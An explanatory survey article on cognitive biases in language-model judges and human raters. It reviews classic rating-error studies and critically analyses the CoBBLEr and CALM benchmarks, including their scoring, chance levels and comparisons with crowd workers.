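# Cognitive biases in language-model judges and in human raters

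## How people and language models are used as raters, and how a bias is tested

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text. Someone gives it a question, one or more answers and usually some criteria, and it returns a verdict. Researchers and companies use such judges to compare chatbots, mark exam answers, label data and train other models. A few years ago, human raters did most of the grading that required reading. They included crowd workers, experts and students in psychology laboratories. Developers still check LLM judges against human judgments. Irrelevant things can sway both kinds of rater, and psychologists had named many of these influences long before language models existed. It takes some care to test whether a model that shows "the halo effect" or "anchoring" is doing what people do under those names.

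### What an LLM judge does

In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks the better one. Li, Jiang and colleagues write both as a single function in *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the C's are the candidate answers and R is the result. The judge scores when n = 1, compares when n = 2, and can rank a list when there are more candidates.

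A judge's scores for single answers do not always match its choices in pairwise comparison. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, describe a judge that gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet does not reliably choose A when comparing them side by side. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. So a bias that appears in pairwise comparison may be absent from single-answer scoring, or the reverse.

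Developers also use LLM judges to train chatbots, by showing a chatbot which of its answers are better. They used to pay people for these preferences. An LLM judge can produce millions of them, either as labels on pairs of answers or as a reward, a number that training pushes the model to raise. A bias probably does more harm here than in a ranking of chatbots, because a model that earns more reward for longer answers will learn to write longer answers.

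Language models took over as judges because the alternatives were poor or expensive. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an output shares with a reference text, but two good answers to an open question may share very few. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts that strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, at a fraction of the cost and time of human rating.

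That figure does not hold everywhere. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) cites a medical benchmark on which a jury of models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. But in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the correlation between a judge and the average of three human raters was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. Some of that shortfall comes from the human raters, because a judge can hardly agree with them more than they agree with one another, and they may not agree much on tasks this subjective.

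*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether a model may replace human raters. The test removes one rater at a time and compares how closely the model and the removed rater each match the remaining raters. The model passes if it does at least as well as at least half of the human raters, after a small allowance for being cheaper. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

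None of this shows that a judge is unbiased. If human raters and the judge both favor long answers too much, the shared bias raises their agreement. Judges fine-tuned on human ratings also inherit the biases in those ratings, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

### Errors that people make when they rate

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. For example, a tired teacher may judge whether an essay reads smoothly instead of whether its argument works. The easier question is usually a decent guide to the harder one. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment in a predictable direction, and many biases arise when a heuristic's easier question gives a misleading answer. The best-known demonstrations date from the 1970s and include Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in which the result of a wheel spin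 pulled people's numerical estimates up or down. Rating noise is random variation in a rater's verdicts on the same item. Unlike bias, it averages out over many ratings.

Thorndike (1920) studied the ratings that army officers gave other soldiers and found the correlations between separate qualities "too high and too even". Averaged across three raters, physique correlated 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. This is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences the ratings for each trait.

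Examiners call severe markers hawks and lenient ones doves. In the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark independently, so a consistent gap between their marks can only come from the examiners. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) used this to compare 1,259 examiners. Differences in severity accounted for 12% of the variance in marks, and differences between candidates for 87%. Correcting for severity would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates, more often from fail to pass than the other way. Severity is also somewhat stable over time. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* found a correlation of 0.402 between an examiner's severity in one version of the examination and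 the next.

A rater of average severity can still distort results by avoiding the ends of the scale, an error psychologists call central tendency. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, studied 18 trained raters of German essays by foreign applicants to German universities. Raters 4 and 18 were about equally strict, but Rater 4's marks were closer to the middle (a standard deviation of 0.76, against 1.01 for Rater 18). Adjusting for such differences moved the 307 applicants by four ranks on average. Without the adjustment, a course that took only the top 20 would have missed three people who belonged in that group. LLM judges seem to have the same bias, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) mentions several studies in which their scores cluster near the middle.

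Order effects appear when raters grade many pieces of work in sequence. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) analysed marks from Canvas, a teaching platform that lists students' work by surname by default. Work graded later received lower marks and ruder comments. UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024) reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between the two ends of the alphabet, which reversed among the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A. The reversal is good evidence that the grading order caused the gap, rather than the surnames. Students graded later also asked for more regrades, which suggests that the marking got worse, not just stricter.

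Crowd workers earn a little for each small task, so they have a reason to hurry. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies with Mechanical Turk*, asked such workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles and comment on them. Close to half of the comments were empty, off topic or pasted in. When the researchers began the task with checkable questions, such as how many images and references the article had, the share of useless comments fell to a few per cent. Careless workers can add a lot of noise to a comparison between people and models, and that noise can hide a bias or be mistaken for one.

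### The same item with and without the cue

Most of these studies have difficulty showing that a mark is too high, because nobody knows what the correct mark is for an essay or a job performance. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) found this problem throughout the research on leniency. Some researchers assumed a true score that they could not observe. Others assumed that the average worker belongs at the midpoint of the scale, which should be false at a firm that selects its staff well. Halo is also hard to establish from high correlations between trait ratings, because good officers might really be good at several things. Saal and colleagues, following Nisbett and Wilson, therefore note that only an experiment can show halo in the strong sense, where a general impression alters a specific judgment that the rater had enough information to make independently.

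To test for a bias, researchers show raters two versions of an item that differ only in a cue, a piece of information that should not change the verdict but may. If the verdicts differ systematically, the cue caused the difference. The test does not require knowing the item's true quality, because it is the same in both versions.

In 1974, David Landy and Harold Sigall ran a controlled test of whether a writer's appearance biases raters. Sixty male students each graded either a well-written or a badly written essay on a scale from 1 to 9. A third of them saw a photograph of an attractive woman who was supposedly the writer, a third saw one of an unattractive woman, and the rest saw no photograph.

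| | Attractive photo | No photo | Unattractive photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good essay | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poor essay | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The condition without a photograph shows that most of the gap between the two photos came from a penalty for the unattractive one. Compared with no photo, the attractive photo raised the mark by only 0.1 points for the good essay and 0.5 for the poor one, while the unattractive photo lowered it by 0.7 and 2.0 points. Without that condition, one would conclude that beauty raises marks. The photo also mattered much more for the poor essay, so a single figure for "the size of the bias" would not describe the effect on either essay.

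Tests of LLM judges use the same design. The experimenter adds a line to the prompt that reports an earlier score, a majority opinion or an author's name, and runs the judge again. Some cues can't be removed. Two answers always appear in some order, for example, so the experimenter swaps them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several suites of such tests, including CoBBLEr and CALM. CoBBLEr covers six cognitive biases. CALM reports a robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the cue is added.

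A bias test on a model needs a plain rerun as a control, because many model judges give different verdicts when they see exactly the same prompt twice. If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts on a rerun and 12% after the cue is added, the cue has had very little effect. It also helps to count how many verdicts change in each direction, since changes from noise go both ways, while changes from a bias go mostly towards the cue.

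Human raters should see the same items, cues and answer format as the model when the two are compared. Such matched comparisons are the strongest evidence on whether people and models share a bias. Comparing a model's result with a classic experiment on undergraduates that used different materials and a different scale can show at most that the two biases are in the same direction.

### When following a cue is reasonable

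A shift towards the cue is an influence. Whether it is also an error depends on what the cue is worth.

Suppose a rater reads two answers and is 60% confident that A is better. The rater then learns that a reviewer who picks the better answer 80% of the time chose B. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the rater's, the odds for B go from 40:60 to (40 × 80):(60 × 20), or 3,200:1,200. B is then about 73% likely to be the better answer, so the rater should switch. If the reviewer were right only half the time, the odds would stay at 40:60 and the rater should stick with A.

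The verdicts of majorities, experts and earlier graders often carry information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, and someone who ignored them in ordinary life would do worse. Even halo partly reflects real correlations between a person's qualities. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, separate these from the illusory correlation that the rater adds, and argue that nobody can cleanly tell the two apart outside a laboratory.

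In a bias test, the experimenter invents the cue, so it is not evidence of which answer is better. The rater usually does not know this. A person or a model told that 85% of readers preferred answer B has no particular reason to suspect a lie. The experimenter can make a stronger case that a shift toward the cue is an error by telling raters that the cue is random or instructing them to judge the text alone. The experimenter can also use questions with known right answers and point the cue at a wrong one. This shows how much the cue reduces accuracy, but trusting a normally reliable source is not foolish merely because it was wrong this time. I would call a shift a plain error only if the rater had been told to ignore the cue or could see that it was irrelevant.

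### Four questions for every bias

When a model and a group of people both shift towards a cue, four questions help to decide how much the two shifts have in common.

1. Is the shift in the same direction as in people?
2. Is it of similar size?
3. Does it respond to the same conditions, such as the strength of the cue, a warning, or the rater's expertise?
4. Does it have the same cause?

Direction is the easiest to establish and proves the least, since a rater that moves at all has only two ways to go. Size can come apart from it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how judges and people rate the verbosity of the same responses. The judges' ratings correlated 0.87 with the length of the response, and the human ratings 0.44. Both lean the same way, and the judges appear to lean much harder. (Length is a fair part of what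 "verbose" means, so neither figure is pure error.)

Comparing the conditions that change a bias is more informative, because a match there is less likely to be accidental. In Landy and Sigall's experiment, the photograph lowered ratings of the poor essay more than ratings of the good one. A model that lowered both ratings by the same amount might match the students' average and still be behaving differently. A model would also differ from people if a warning made them discount a cue but didn't change the model's verdicts.

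The cause of a bias is the hardest thing to establish. Pei and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains much of the drop in marks as graders work through a pile, and other research on sequential judgments points to contrast with the previous item. A language model that scores each essay in a fresh prompt can have neither problem, because nothing carries over from one essay to the next. If it scored fifty essays in one long prompt and gave the later ones lower marks, the pattern would look human, but rest breaks would not fix it. Training on human ratings makes the cause even harder to identify, because a model can learn to reproduce biased human verdicts without acquiring whatever caused the bias in people.

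### Why percentage points mislead

Most pairwise studies report the size of a bias as the number of percentage points a cue adds to one answer's share of the verdicts, but that number also depends on rating noise.

Let d be the real difference in quality between answers A and B, and b the push that the cue gives towards A, in the same units. On each occasion the rater perceives d + b plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and picks A if the total is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of picking A is

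Φ((d + b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take two equally good answers, so d = 0, and a bias of b = 0.2. A noisy rater with σ = 1 picks A with probability Φ(0.2), or 58%. A consistent rater with σ = 0.25 picks A with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%. Without the cue both would have been at 50%. One seems to have a bias of 8 points and the other a bias of 29, and the bias is identical.

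With answers of unequal quality the picture turns round:

| Quality difference d | Noisy rater (σ = 1), without → with cue | Consistent rater (σ = 0.25), without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% → 58% | 50% → 79% |
| 0.5 | 69% → 76% | 97.7% → 99.7% |
| 1 | 84% → 88% | over 99.9% → over 99.9% |

When A is clearly better, the consistent rater already picks it nearly every time, so the cue has almost no measurable effect and the rater looks unbiased. Two studies of the same raters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is more biased if one used close pairs and the other used lopsided ones.

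Close pairs will exaggerate a model's bias relative to a human's where the model is the steadier rater. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that in some settings automated judges produce a more stable consensus than individual human raters do. Stability does not guarantee accuracy, however. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel.

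Correlations have the same weakness. If judges and people gave length the same weight but the human ratings contained about 3.6 times as much noise, the correlations for verbosity would still be 0.87 and 0.44, and these figures alone cannot rule that out.

Researchers can separate a rater's bias from its noise by varying the quality difference and finding the point where the rater is indifferent. In the example, B has to be better by 0.2 to cancel the cue's effect in favour of A, whether the rater is noisy or consistent. Researchers who study examinations separate bias and noise in a similar way. McManus and colleagues treat severity as a fixed amount subtracted from a candidate's chances, measured in log-odds, and *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes an extension in which a rater's severity also varies at random from one rating to the next.

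Single-answer scoring avoids part of the problem because noise averages out of a mean score. However, the size of the measured shift depends on how much of the scale a rater uses. A rater who compresses all scores into the range from 2 to 4 will show half the shift of one who spreads the same judgments from 1 to 5.

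## CoBBLEr, which tested six biases on models and four of them on people

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced CoBBLEr, the Cognitive Bias Benchmark for LLMs as Evaluators. They had 16 language models judge one another's answers and measured six biases, most of them named after effects in human psychology. They also ran four of the six tests on crowd workers. A revised version, published in August 2024, included a few newer models. All of these models are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The human results remain more useful, as does the design, which many later tests of LLM judges have followed and newer ones still borrow from.

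### How the models judged one another

Koo and colleagues took 25 questions from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They took another 25 from StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre, who was born three centuries after her death.

Every model answered every question and then judged pairs of these answers. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so 50 questions give 5,250 comparisons. Each judge made every comparison twice, for 10,500 verdicts per test. The prompt contained the question, a reference answer and two answers labelled "System Star" and "System Square". The judge had to choose the more coherent of the two, without declaring a tie or giving an explanation. The judges ran at a temperature of 1.0, so they could reply differently to the same prompt.

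Koo and colleagues call four of the biases implicit, because they need no added cue, and the other two induced, because an extra sentence in the prompt triggers them.

| Bias | What the name means for people | What CoBBLEr measures |
|---|---|---|
| Order (implicit) | Preferring an option for its place in a list | How often the judge picks the first answer in both orders, or the last in both |
| Compassion fade (implicit) | Feeling and giving less as the number of people in need grows | Whether the order scores change when real model names replace the aliases |
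| Egocentric (implicit) | Thinking too highly of oneself or one's own ideas | How often the judge picks its own answer |
| Salience (implicit) | Giving too much weight to whatever stands out | How often the preferred answer is the longer one |
| Bandwagon (induced) | Adopting a view because most others hold it | How often the judge picks whichever answer a fake majority prefers |
| Attentional (induced) | Attention drawn to some things at the expense of others | How often the judge picks whichever answer a pointless remark mentions |

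Of CoBBLEr's tests, the bandwagon test most closely matches the bias it is named after. It adds the line "85% of people believe that System Star is better", and the second run names System Square instead. The salience test matches less closely because a long answer stands out but may also contain more information, and CoBBLEr did not artificially lengthen answers to separate the effects of length and content.

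The attentional test adds remarks such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples", or one about a system's 60-second handstand. Psychologists use "attentional bias" for tendencies such as an anxious person's readiness to notice threats. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, describe CoBBLEr's version more narrowly as distraction. That isn't quite right either, because the score counts only verdicts for the system in the remark, whereas distraction makes a person's judgment worse in no particular direction. A judge that was merely confused by the remark would get a low score. Koo and colleagues also intended to count a sharp drop in usable replies as distraction, which seems to matter for some models. When Sumita and colleagues reran the test on GPT-3.5, the model almost never favored the mentioned answer, but 29% of its replies broke the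 required format.

### Compassion fade without the compassion

Compassion fade is the worst misnomer of the six. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for a decline in positive feeling and in helping as the number of needy people rises. *Helping one or helping many* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on this tendency to give more to one sufferer than to a large group with the same needs. CoBBLEr's test involves nobody in need and always uses two answers. It replaces the labels "System Star" and "System Square" with names such as GPT-4 and Alpaca. Koo and colleagues kept very little of the original definition, though they acknowledge that they modified it for their purposes.

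The closest effect in research on charity is probably the identified victim effect, people's tendency to give more to a victim they can identify. The evidence for that effect is not firm either. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known experiment on it with 2,003 people and found no support for it with single victims. A better comparison would be a wine taster who can see the label on the bottle.

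Later papers have kept the name anyway. *Justice or Prejudice* (2024), the paper that introduced CALM, uses it for revealing the identities of the models being judged. *BiasScope* (2026) still lists it and describes the human version as reduced attention to anonymous individuals, which is not what the charity researchers found.

The score is also hard to interpret. It counts the pairs in which the judge picks whichever answer comes first in both orders, or whichever comes last in both, and compares that count with the one under anonymous labels. A judge that always chose the most famous name would pick the same answer in both orders and score zero, as would a judge that ignored the names.

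GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. With anonymous labels, it picked the first answer both times in 17% of pairs and the last both times in 6%. With real model names, the figures were 46% and 33%, so it reversed its verdict on 79% of pairs. Random guessing would produce reversals on only half, and a preference for famous names would produce none. The prompt may be the cause, because it labelled the answers with model names but still asked for a reply of the form "System _ is better".

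Reruns have produced conflicting results. Sumita and colleagues found almost no change for GPT-4, with scores of 0.062 and 0.073 under real names against 0.062 and 0.090 under aliases. *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)* (2024), which used the benchmark to test newer judges, again reports a high compassion score for GPT-4, 0.399. The result seems to depend on details of the setup, so I would be wary of using it to draw conclusions about how names influence judges.

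### What an unbiased judge would score

Koo and colleagues compare most scores with a chance level of 0.25. Suppose a judge sees the same pair twice, and the cue names answer A the first time and answer B the second. A judge that picks at random chooses the named answer with probability 1/2 each time, so it does so both times with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability of picking the first answer in both orders is also 1/4, for the same reason. Simulated random picks gave values of 0.24 and 0.25. For salience the chance level is 0.5, because the preferred answer is either the longer or the shorter one.

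A coin-flipper is only one kind of unbiased judge, however. Take a judge that ignores the cue and picks A with probability q every time. It picks the named answer on both occasions with probability

q(1 − q),

which is 0.25 if q is 0.5, 0.09 if q is 0.9, and 0 if the judge always makes the same choice. Sumita and colleagues accordingly give 0 as the score of an unaffected judge. That is correct for a perfectly consistent judge, and 0.25 is correct for one that guesses. A score well above 0.25 therefore shows that the cue had an effect, but a score below 0.25 does not show that it had none.

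Counting the pairs in which the judge goes against the cue both times would solve the problem. Let F be the share of pairs in which the judge follows the cue twice, O the share in which it opposes the cue twice, and S the share in which it picks A twice. The judge then picks A in F + S of the verdicts when the cue names A, and in O + S when the cue names B. Moving the cue from B to A therefore raises A's share by F − O, and noise cancels out in this difference. CoBBLEr reports both F and O for order, but only F for the bandwagon and attentional tests.

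CoBBLEr's significance tests have the same weakness, since they compare the order scores with random picking. GPT-4's results differed greatly from chance, but mostly because it reversed its verdicts much less often than it would have by picking at random.

### What the models scored

The table shows seven of the 16 models, with the human raters in the last row.

| Judge | Order: first / last | Egocentric: aliases / real names | Salience | Bandwagon | Attentional |
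|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.78 / 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.38 / 0.03 | 0.58 / 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| InstructGPT | 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Cohere | 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
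| Mistral 7B | 0.42 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Baize 7B | 0.00 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Human raters | 0.20 / 0.18 | not tested | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Some of the other models could hardly do the task. LLaMA gave a usable reply to only 3% of the bandwagon prompts, so its score of 0.00 on that bias is meaningless.

ChatGPT and Vicuna have similar bandwagon scores, but a follow-up experiment suggests different reasons. Koo and colleagues changed the fake statistic so that 0% of people preferred the named answer. ChatGPT's score fell from 0.86 to 0.00, so it was using the number. Vicuna's barely moved, from 0.81 to 0.79. Vicuna also scored 0.78 on the attentional test, where the extra sentence mentioned only a liking for fruit. It was therefore not deferring to a majority, since it picked the named answer about equally often in all three cases.

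The egocentric scores are harder to interpret. With anonymous labels, GPT-4 picked its own answer 78% of the time, but an unbiased judge would pick GPT-4's answer 24% of the time only if GPT-4 wrote no better than Koala or Alpaca. Koo and colleagues accept that strong models may deserve to win, but give two reasons to suspect bias. First, GPT-4 and ChatGPT both favor their own answers, so they disagree. But each model's answers were compared with those of 14 others, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT could both fairly beat most of the remaining 13. Second, all the models' answers had similar BERTScores, between about 0.81 and 0.86. But BERTScore measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, and a fluent wrong answer can score about as high as a right one.

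The first version of the paper includes two examples in which GPT-4 ranked its own answer first. Human raters also ranked GPT-4's answer first when the question was whether people in Korea under Japanese rule watched *Iron Chef*, but they preferred Baize's answer on why classical music still sounds good after centuries. To separate self-preference from good judgment, a test has to control for answer quality, as some later tests do.

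Under real names, GPT-4 reversed its verdict on 79% of pairs. Koo and colleagues don't count a reversed pair as a choice of either answer, so GPT-4's self-preference score could be at most 0.21. Its drop from 0.78 to 0.06 therefore doesn't show that it favored its own answers less. Sumita and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the label alone by moving a "(You)" tag from one anonymous answer to the other. GPT-4 chose the tagged answer both times in only 2.5% of pairs.

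Answer quality also makes the salience scores harder to interpret. When GPT-4 preferred a large model's answer, that answer was the longer one 71% of the time, compared with 46% when it preferred a small model's answer. Koo and colleagues describe such differences as small, but a 25-point gap suggests that length is confounded with which model wrote the answer.

### The human study

For each test, Koo and colleagues recruited 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The workers first had to pass three practice questions. They worked in 25 groups of three, and each group received 30 comparisons about a single question, for 750 comparisons per test. The salience score reuses the verdicts from the order test. Workers earned $2.50 for a job that took 47 to 57 minutes on average, or about $3 an hour, so some may well have hurried.

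According to the paper's appendix, each worker's 30 comparisons were 15 different pairs, each shown twice, with the order reversed or the cue moved to the other answer. Koo and colleagues divided the number of biased pairs by 15. Chance is therefore 0.25 for people, as it is for models, and the human bandwagon score of 0.47 is nearly double that. If workers had seen each pair only once, guessing would have led them to agree with the fake majority half the time, and a score of 0.47 would show no bias.

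When two answers are equally good, a score of 0.47 corresponds to picking the majority's supposed favorite about 69% of the time, because 0.69 × 0.69 is roughly 0.47. ChatGPT's score of 0.86 corresponds to about 93%.

The attentional score of 0.35 is more surprising. It suggests that people leaned towards an answer because a note said that its author liked apples and oranges. Perhaps workers in a hurry took any added note as a hint. If merely naming an answer is enough for a score of 0.35, the claim about the majority adds only 0.12 to the bandwagon score. Running the 0% experiment on people would have helped to check this, but Koo and colleagues ran it only on models.

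CoBBLEr's human test was close to its model test, and the main difference was memory. A model judged each comparison with no memory of the others, while a person saw both versions of a pair in one sitting. Someone who read that 85% preferred System A, and later that 85% preferred System B for the same two answers, had good reason to ignore both claims. This probably lowered the human scores on the induced biases.

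Koo and colleagues left compassion fade out of the human tests because they thought model names would not influence people, and egocentric bias because people had not written any of the answers. Neither obstacle seems serious, since researchers could show raters the names of well-known chatbots, or ask them to write answers and judge those along with the rest.

### How closely the rankings agreed

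In a separate task, six workers ranked 13 models' answers to each of the 50 questions. Koo and colleagues compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a list. For two rankings A and B of 13 items it is

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) · |A[1:d] ∩ B[1:d]| / d, summed from d = 1 to 13,

where A[1:d] is the set of the top d items in A. At each depth d, the formula takes the share of items that the two top-d lists have in common. With p = 0.8, about 86% of the weight falls on the first five places.

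The average score was 0.54 between two people and 0.44 between a person and a model. The paper calls the second figure 44% agreement, which misleadingly suggests that people and models agreed nearly half the time. Two random rankings share d/13 of their top d items on average, which gives a score of about 0.31 under the formula. Two identical rankings score about 0.95, because the sum stops at 13. On that scale, people agreed with one another only modestly, and with the models somewhat less.

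The average also hides differences between models. Models with over 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) averaged 0.49 in one size group and 0.48 in the next larger group. Five of the 15 pairs of human raters agreed less than that. The format may also have lowered the models' figures, because the workers ranked a whole list while Koo and colleagues built each model's ranking from the wins in its pairwise comparisons.

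The first version of the paper had the opposite result, with agreement of 0.478 among people and 0.496 between people and models. Koo and colleagues had compared the models with a combined ranking from all six workers, which averages out much of the individual noise. The revised method compares each model with one person at a time, which is fairer when the benchmark is agreement between two people.

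### Were the models more biased than people?

Koo and colleagues conclude that most of the models show more cognitive bias than humans do. Their results support this conclusion well for order, fairly well for the bandwagon effect, weakly for salience, and not at all for attentional bias.

The order result is stronger than the revised paper makes it look. The revised paper's human table gives only the larger figure, 0.20, but the first version reports that people picked whichever answer came first both times in 20% of pairs and whichever came last both times in 18%. Their choices often changed with the order, but almost equally in each direction, so their net preference for the first position was only 2 percentage points. All 16 models had a larger net preference for one position, from 10 points for InstructGPT to 95 for Baize.

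People were close to neutral on salience, the preference for longer or shorter answers, with a score of 0.52. Their score could not have fallen below 0.5, because Koo and colleagues reported whichever of the two preferences was larger. Among the 12 models that gave usable replies to at least half of the order prompts, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Most of these models scored higher than people, though several only slightly.

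Twelve models also gave usable replies to at least half of the bandwagon prompts. They averaged 0.68, and all but GPT-4 and Falcon scored above the human 0.47. On the attentional test, 13 models met the same standard and averaged 0.32, slightly below the human 0.35. Eight of the 13 were less distracted than people. The first version of the paper acknowledged that people were more distracted than three of its four size groups of models, but the revised version concludes that humans were less affected by both induced biases.

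That conclusion fits Vicuna, the only model in the revised human table, but Vicuna represents the models poorly. Its attentional score was the third highest of the 16, and it tended to follow any sentence that named an answer. When Koo and colleagues allowed ties in another experiment, Vicuna called 99% of pairs a tie. Its scores therefore reflect forced choices between answers when it had almost no preference. GPT-4 called only 1% of pairs a tie, and if it had replaced Vicuna in the table, people would have appeared more biased than the model on both induced tests.

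GPT-4's scores of exactly zero call for some caution. It reversed its verdict on 23% of pairs in the order test, so it would probably follow the cue twice by accident now and then. Sumita and colleagues measured a bandwagon score of 0.214 for GPT-4, and *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)* reports 0.098. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, the same two reruns gave 0.524 and 0.877. Scores on this test evidently vary with the model version and the setup, but GPT-4 stayed well below the human score of 0.47 in both reruns.

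Newer judges have mostly behaved like GPT-4. In *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 0.09 on the bandwagon test, and all ten models scored below 0.02 on distraction. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a different test and found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 95.4% of the time despite a majority cue.

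## CALM and JudgeBiasBench, which add cues and count changed verdicts

CoBBLEr's two added cues were stock sentences that fit any pair of answers. A fake citation or an angry tone has to suit the answer it goes into, so writing hundreds of them by hand is slow. In later suites, a language model writes these cues and a program counts the changed verdicts. *BiasScope* also uses a language model to look for biases that nobody has listed yet.

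Ye, Wang and colleagues presented CALM, the Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases, in *Justice or Prejudice* in October 2024. The six judges they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, but later studies still use CALM's cues and measures.

### How CALM builds and scores a test

Ye and colleagues assembled three sets of questions. The fact-related set has 500 problems from mathematics and science tests. For each problem, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that reach the same result but differ in clarity. The alignment set has 439 questions, on topics ranging from code to role play, taken from datasets for training chatbots. Each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. The third set has 500 open questions and is used in only one of the twelve tests.

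Some cues come from a template, such as the line "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better". Others are edits that GPT-4-Turbo is instructed to make to an answer, such as lengthening it without adding information or inventing a book reference with an author, year and page number. These edits are meant to preserve the answer's correctness and meaning.

Let yᵢ be the judge's verdict on pair i, ŷᵢ its verdict once the cue is there, and y′ᵢ its verdict when it simply sees the original prompt again. Over N pairs, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

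RR = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ],  CR = (1/N) Σ 1[y′ᵢ = yᵢ],

where 1[…] counts 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they differ. Suppose that 5 of 100 verdicts change on a plain repeat and 20 change with the cue. Then CR is 0.95, RR is 0.80, and the difference of 0.15 means that about 15 verdicts changed beyond the judge's own inconsistency. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, which reran nine of CALM's tests in October 2026, uses the name "excess" for this difference.

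The table gives the excess in percentage points for three of the judges. Fallacy oversight is interpreted the opposite way, because a judge should change its verdict once the better answer's reasoning becomes fallacious. Its figures show how many of these fallacious answers the judge still preferred.

| Bias | What changes in the second run | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
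| Position | The answers swap places | 34.0 | 14.9 | 8.3 |
| Verbosity | The worse answer gets padding | 9.8 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Compassion fade | Model names replace neutral labels | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Bandwagon | A line claims that 60 to 90% of people prefer one answer | 21.8 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
| Distraction | A line mentions that one assistant loves pasta | 19.3 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| Fallacy oversight | The better answer's reasoning stops making sense | 8.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
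| Authority | An answer gains a fake book reference, web address or quotation | 24.4 | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Sentiment | An answer turns cheerful, sad, angry or fearful | 19.4 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| Diversity | A line gives one assistant an identity, such as refugee or Muslim | 22.7 | 11.1 | 0.1 |

The other three tests need different measures. In the chain-of-thought test, the judge solves the question itself before judging, which raised accuracy by 1 to 7%. In the refinement-awareness test, the judge scores a revised answer with and without seeing the earlier draft, and the scores changed by −5% to +2%. The self-enhancement test compares the scores a model gives its own answers with the scores other models give them.

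### What the subtraction can miss

The diversity results would be misleading without the consistency rate. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.5% of its verdicts when a line gave one assistant a minority identity, but it also changed 14.4% when it repeated the judgments without that line.

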